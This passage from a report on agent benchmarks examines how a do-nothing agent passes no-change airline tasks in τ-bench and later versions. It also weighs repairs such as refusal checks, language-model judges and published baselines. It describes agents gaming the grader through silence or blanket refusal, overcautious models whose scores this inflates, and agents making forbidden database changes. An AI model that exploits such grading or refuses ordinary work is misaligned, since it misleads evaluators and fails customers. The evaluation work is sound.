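Removing the faulty tasks also changes the mix of tasks. Only four of the 24 answer keys that the Amazon audit found faulty lack a write action. If Princeton removed the same 24 tasks, which seems likely because it cites that audit, the do-nothing agent lost at most four of its 19 passes. It would then pass at least 15 of the remaining 26 tasks, or 58%, and beat five of the 13 agents on the cleaned list. Part of the rise in real agents' scores may also come from the larger share of tasks that call for a refusal.

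Cuadron and colleagues avoided most of this problem by correcting the tasks and keeping all 50. Their corrected keys removed the write actions from four tasks and added write actions to four that had none, so the do-nothing agent should still score about 38%. They ran the same three models on both versions and averaged three runs. The last column below shows the worst case, in which a model passed every no-change task on the corrected version and earned none of those passes.

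| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks | Corrected score minus 38 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 40.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 34.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 20.5% |

Even on that assumption, the original score was too high by about 4 points for GPT-5, 17 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 29 for Qwen3-Thinking. If most of the models' refusals were legitimate, the original scores were too low. The researchers also added missing details to the customers' instructions, so part of the rise may come from somewhat easier tasks rather than corrected grading.

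## How was the claim repeated, and has the benchmark been repaired?

The 38% result spread mostly through the researchers themselves. Zhu and colleagues released their paper in July 2025, and Kang then presented the result in a blog post and a short talk around the time of NeurIPS that winter. Established news outlets seem to have barely covered it. The wording changed as the result was repeated, and some versions go beyond what the experiment showed.

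| Where | Wording | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Paper, abstract | τ-bench "counts empty responses as successful" | True only of no-change tasks |
| Paper, introduction | The do-nothing agent "outperforms" one based on GPT-4o | True of the first published airline score, false for retail |
| Paper, findings | "overestimating performance by 38%" | Misleading, since real agents fail many no-change tasks |
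| Kang's post | Passes "38% of airline tasks" | Accurate |
| Kang's post | Passes "38% of tasks" | Wrong for the whole benchmark |
| Kang's post | "up to 100% misestimation" | Needs "relative" and the name of the benchmark |
| Kang's talk | Outperforms o4-mini-high | True in one set-up, false in another |
| Summary of the talk | Outperforms o3-mini | No score given |

The abstract leaves out the 38% and the word "airline", so a reader could think an empty response passes any τ-bench task. Kang's post gives the correct figure near the top but omits "airline" further down. Across both parts of the benchmark, the do-nothing agent passes about 26 of 165 tasks, or 16%.

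The post also omits "in relative terms" from the 100% figure, which most likely comes from SWE-Lancer, not τ-bench's airline tasks. Kang's footnote gives a range of 1.6% to 100% across the ten benchmarks, although the paper found no validity flaw in one of them, Cybench.

The do-nothing agent's 38% on the airline tasks beats GPT-4o's original 35.2%, but not the 42% that GPT-4o later reached on the τ-bench leaderboard. In the talk, which the AI safety organisation FAR.AI published on 30 November 2025, Kang said that doing nothing beats "o4-mini-high", meaning OpenAI's o4-mini set to reason at length. The written summary has o3-mini instead, which is probably a slip, since o3-mini does not appear in the transcript.

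The do-nothing agent's 38% beats one of the two scores that Princeton's HAL reports for o4-mini (18%) but not the other (56%). *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the paper behind HAL, confirms that the 18% came from HAL's general-purpose agent. GPT-5 scored 30% in the same set-up, which is also lower than doing nothing. Kang's comparison is therefore correct for o4-mini with that agent, but it is little evidence of how o4-mini performs in general.

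### The researchers' patch

On the GitHub page for the checklist, UIUC Kang Lab announces a patch for τ-bench, after which a do-nothing agent no longer gets "scores as high as 38%". In the announcement, the group doesn't say which rule it changed or what the agent scores now, and it doesn't mention the data-dumping agent. On the same page, the group describes the repair for SWE-Lancer (putting the test files inside a second password-protected archive), but for τ-bench it only explains how to reproduce the two exploits.

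The announcement is dated 14 June 2024, which must be wrong because Yao and colleagues did not publish τ-bench until later that month. The year should presumably be 2025, since a neighbouring entry dated May 2024 reports a paper's acceptance at a 2025 conference.

The critics' patch is in their own repository, so it helps only those who download and apply it. Sierra does not appear to have replied publicly to the finding. On the original benchmark's page, Yao and colleagues tell users to move to τ²-bench, which they say includes code fixes.

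### What τ²-bench and τ³-bench changed

τ²-bench came out on 10 June 2025, according to the news page of Victor Barres, one of its developers at Sierra. That was about a month before Zhu and colleagues released their paper, so it can't have been a response to it. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, mainly wanted to test situations in which the customer has to act as well. They added a telecom section where the simulated customer also has tools, and the agent has to talk the customer through a repair. They also built a program that assembles new tasks from smaller, checkable parts.

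τ³-bench followed on 18 March 2026. It added spoken conversations and a banking section in which the agent has to search through documents. It also included more than 75 task fixes, which Sierra credits to the Amazon audit by Cuadron and colleagues. The fixes remove wrong actions from answer keys, clarify instructions and correct impossible conditions. In its summary of the changes, Sierra mentions neither the do-nothing agent nor Zhu and colleagues.

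These repairs fix wrong answer keys, but a do-nothing agent can still pass a task whose answer key is correctly empty. If a repair removes the only write action from a key, the agent may even pass a task it used to fail.

### Can silence still pass?

An agent that does nothing can still pass at least some airline tasks. OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to many AI models, runs these tasks continuously and explains the results in *τ²-Bench: Airline* (2026). The grader still checks only the final database and any required text, as it did in 2024. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), a paper on training customer-service agents, also describes two rule-based checks that determine whether an agent passes an airline or retail task.

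In one task, a customer wants to cancel a basic economy booking that is more than 24 hours old and has no insurance. The policy forbids the cancellation, which makes this a no-change task, so an agent that does nothing passes. The task includes a note that the agent should refuse, but the grader never checks it.

OpenAI's GPT-4o mini handled this task properly in one run, looking up the booking and citing the 24-hour rule. In another run it cancelled the flight and promised a $208 refund, and the grader failed it. But OpenRouter points out that an agent would also pass if it refused to help any customer or immediately transferred the call to a human.

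The agent can pass only if the conversation ends, because any run that reaches the 200-step limit scores zero. The conversation ends if the customer gives up or the agent transfers the call.

*Veritas* flagged 24 airline tasks in τ²-bench. If none of them requires any text, an agent that does nothing useful could score 48%, ten percentage points more than on the original version. That is an upper limit based on the answer keys, and nobody appears to have published a measured score.

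### Requiring the agent to refuse

Removing the no-change tasks would stop agents from earning points by doing nothing, but the benchmark would no longer test whether agents make improper changes. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, on τ²-bench. Without any safeguard, the models changed the database in 58 of 300 airline conversations even though the task called for no change. This happened in only 2 of 240 retail conversations, probably because few retail tasks call for a refusal.

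Adding a required text to these tasks would be a less drastic repair, but the literal search already causes trouble with numbers. An agent that reports savings of "$23,552.50" fails if the key contains "23553". Refusals would be even harder to check. A program that sends every customer the same apology will pass if the required text is something general like "cannot", while an agent that explains the rule in other words will fail if the text is more specific, such as "basic economy".

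The grader could also require the agent to look up the booking first. *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, Microsoft's account of another benchmark, warns against prescribing an agent's steps, because a good agent may check records in a different order or skip a lookup it doesn't need. That objection is weaker when the grader requires only one lookup and the agent can't know the ticket type without it. Someone would still have to add these lookups to the answer keys and decide which tools count. An agent could also open the booking and then refuse for the wrong reason.

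τ²-bench already calculates the share of expected actions that an agent carries out, according to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, but passing doesn't depend on it. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) takes this approach further on the original τ-bench, with separate audits of what the agent did and what it told the customer about the policy.

Another option is to have the agent record its refusal in the database. In an example from Microsoft, a hotel guest asks for a quiet room, and the agent has to add the request to the booking and close a support ticket with the right outcome. An airline benchmark could similarly require the agent to close a ticket as "refused". An agent that does nothing would then fail the existing database check, and the grader wouldn't need to interpret any text. This would require a new tool and new answer keys, and researchers couldn't compare the new scores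 with the old ones. An agent that refuses everything could still pass if it closed the tickets correctly.

### Can a language model judge the refusal?

A language model can recognise a refusal however the agent words it, but its judgments can be unreliable. In Im's study, GPT-4.1 mini read 2,160 conversations from τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks, with the tool calls but without the answer key, and judged whether the agent had succeeded in each. When it judged the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with τ²-bench's own grading on only 56.2% of conversations. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark failed.

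To find out which side was wrong when they disagreed, Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the conversations by hand. The agent had made a forbidden change in 11 of them. The table shows how several graders handled those 11 conversations and the 55 in which the agent had done everything right. The judges in the table read the full conversations, whereas the judge in the main experiment read shortened ones and passed all 11 forbidden changes.

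| Grader | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| τ²-bench's own grading | 0 | 9 |

Giving the smaller model the policy changed almost nothing, but the stronger model failed most of the good agents once it had the policy. The sample had only eleven forbidden changes, and Im was one of the two people who labelled the conversations. Still, a developer who chose either judge for its consistency would get badly distorted scores.

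Im also tried a check that needs no language model. It compares whether the task called for a change with whether the agent made one. This caught all 11 forbidden changes and failed only two of the 55 correct conversations. But it would not catch the do-nothing agent, because when a task calls for no change and the agent makes none, the check labels the result a "correct refusal".

*PROBE* (2026), a paper on auditing whether agents follow policies, reports a judge that was too strict. The judge flagged 159 of 207 cases as violations. Its agreement with two human annotators was close to chance, although the annotators agreed with each other almost perfectly. On one critical rule, none of the violations it flagged was real.

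These studies mostly asked whether a judge can replace other grading. For the do-nothing problem, the judge would only have to be added to the database check:

r = r_action × r_output × r_judge

The forbidden changes in Im's sample would still fail under this formula, because r_action would be 0. A lenient judge can't make the existing grade more generous, but it might pass silent runs, just as WebArena's judge accepted empty replies. One that is too strict would fail agents that had refused properly, so developers would need to test the judge on both silent runs and good refusals before using it.

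Asking the judge narrower questions may help. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer service in regulated industries, gives GPT-5.6 Sol a checklist written for each task and requires evidence for every finding. In Im's study, the same model became too strict when it received the whole policy. The checklist may prevent that, but a single item wrongly marked as failed would still fail the agent's run on the judge's part of the grade.

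### How Thinkingbox combines the checks

Microsoft's benchmark uses a language model for grading only where checking the database isn't enough. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes its 507 tasks, which cover retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. Every task includes a check of the final database, and 30 also include a check of the agent's last reply. As in τ-bench, the agent has to pass every check.

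In the quiet-room task, fixed code checks the booking and the ticket, then a language model judges, yes or no, whether the agent told the guest that the room is subject to availability. The agent fails if it tells the guest this but never updates the booking, or if it updates the booking but promises the room.

The same kind of question could be used to check whether an airline agent refused a cancellation and gave the correct reason. However, the reply isn't checked in 477 of the 507 tasks. Silence may be a smaller problem there, because Li and colleagues list at least one action for every task, though they don't say whether these counts include lookups. If they do, the correct outcome of a task could still leave the database unchanged.

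The benchmark is difficult for current models. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of the tasks on a single attempt but 47.5% on all 20 attempts. For Kimi K3, the figures were 57.4% and 17.6%.

### Publishing the score of a trivial agent

The easiest remedy is to keep the grading as it is and report what a do-nothing agent scores, as Zhu and colleagues' checklist recommends. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) did this for the original retail tasks without running a language model. An empty run passed 5 of the 115 tasks, slightly fewer than the roughly seven implied by Zhu and colleagues' 6%. The reason for the difference is unclear.

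A published baseline wouldn't stop an agent from earning points by doing nothing, and developers who train agents on the benchmark's grades would still reward inaction. The baseline also needs updating whenever someone changes the answer keys.

OpenRouter warns that "the floor is high" on the current airline tasks because many of them reward inaction, and that this inflates the scores of overly cautious models. It doesn't give a baseline. The high floor is an advantage for OpenRouter's own purpose, which is to find out whether the same model works equally well when different providers run it, rather than to measure how capable the model is.

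As of 20 November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 led its list with 80.0%, followed by Alibaba's Qwen3.5 397B with 79.5%. The first 20 entries were within 3.3 points of each other, and some scores varied by more than that between runs, so their order means little. The scores also depend on the model that plays the customer, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which makes them hard to compare with airline scores from other papers.

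The lowest of the 141 entries scored 12%, so even a high floor is not a guaranteed minimum.
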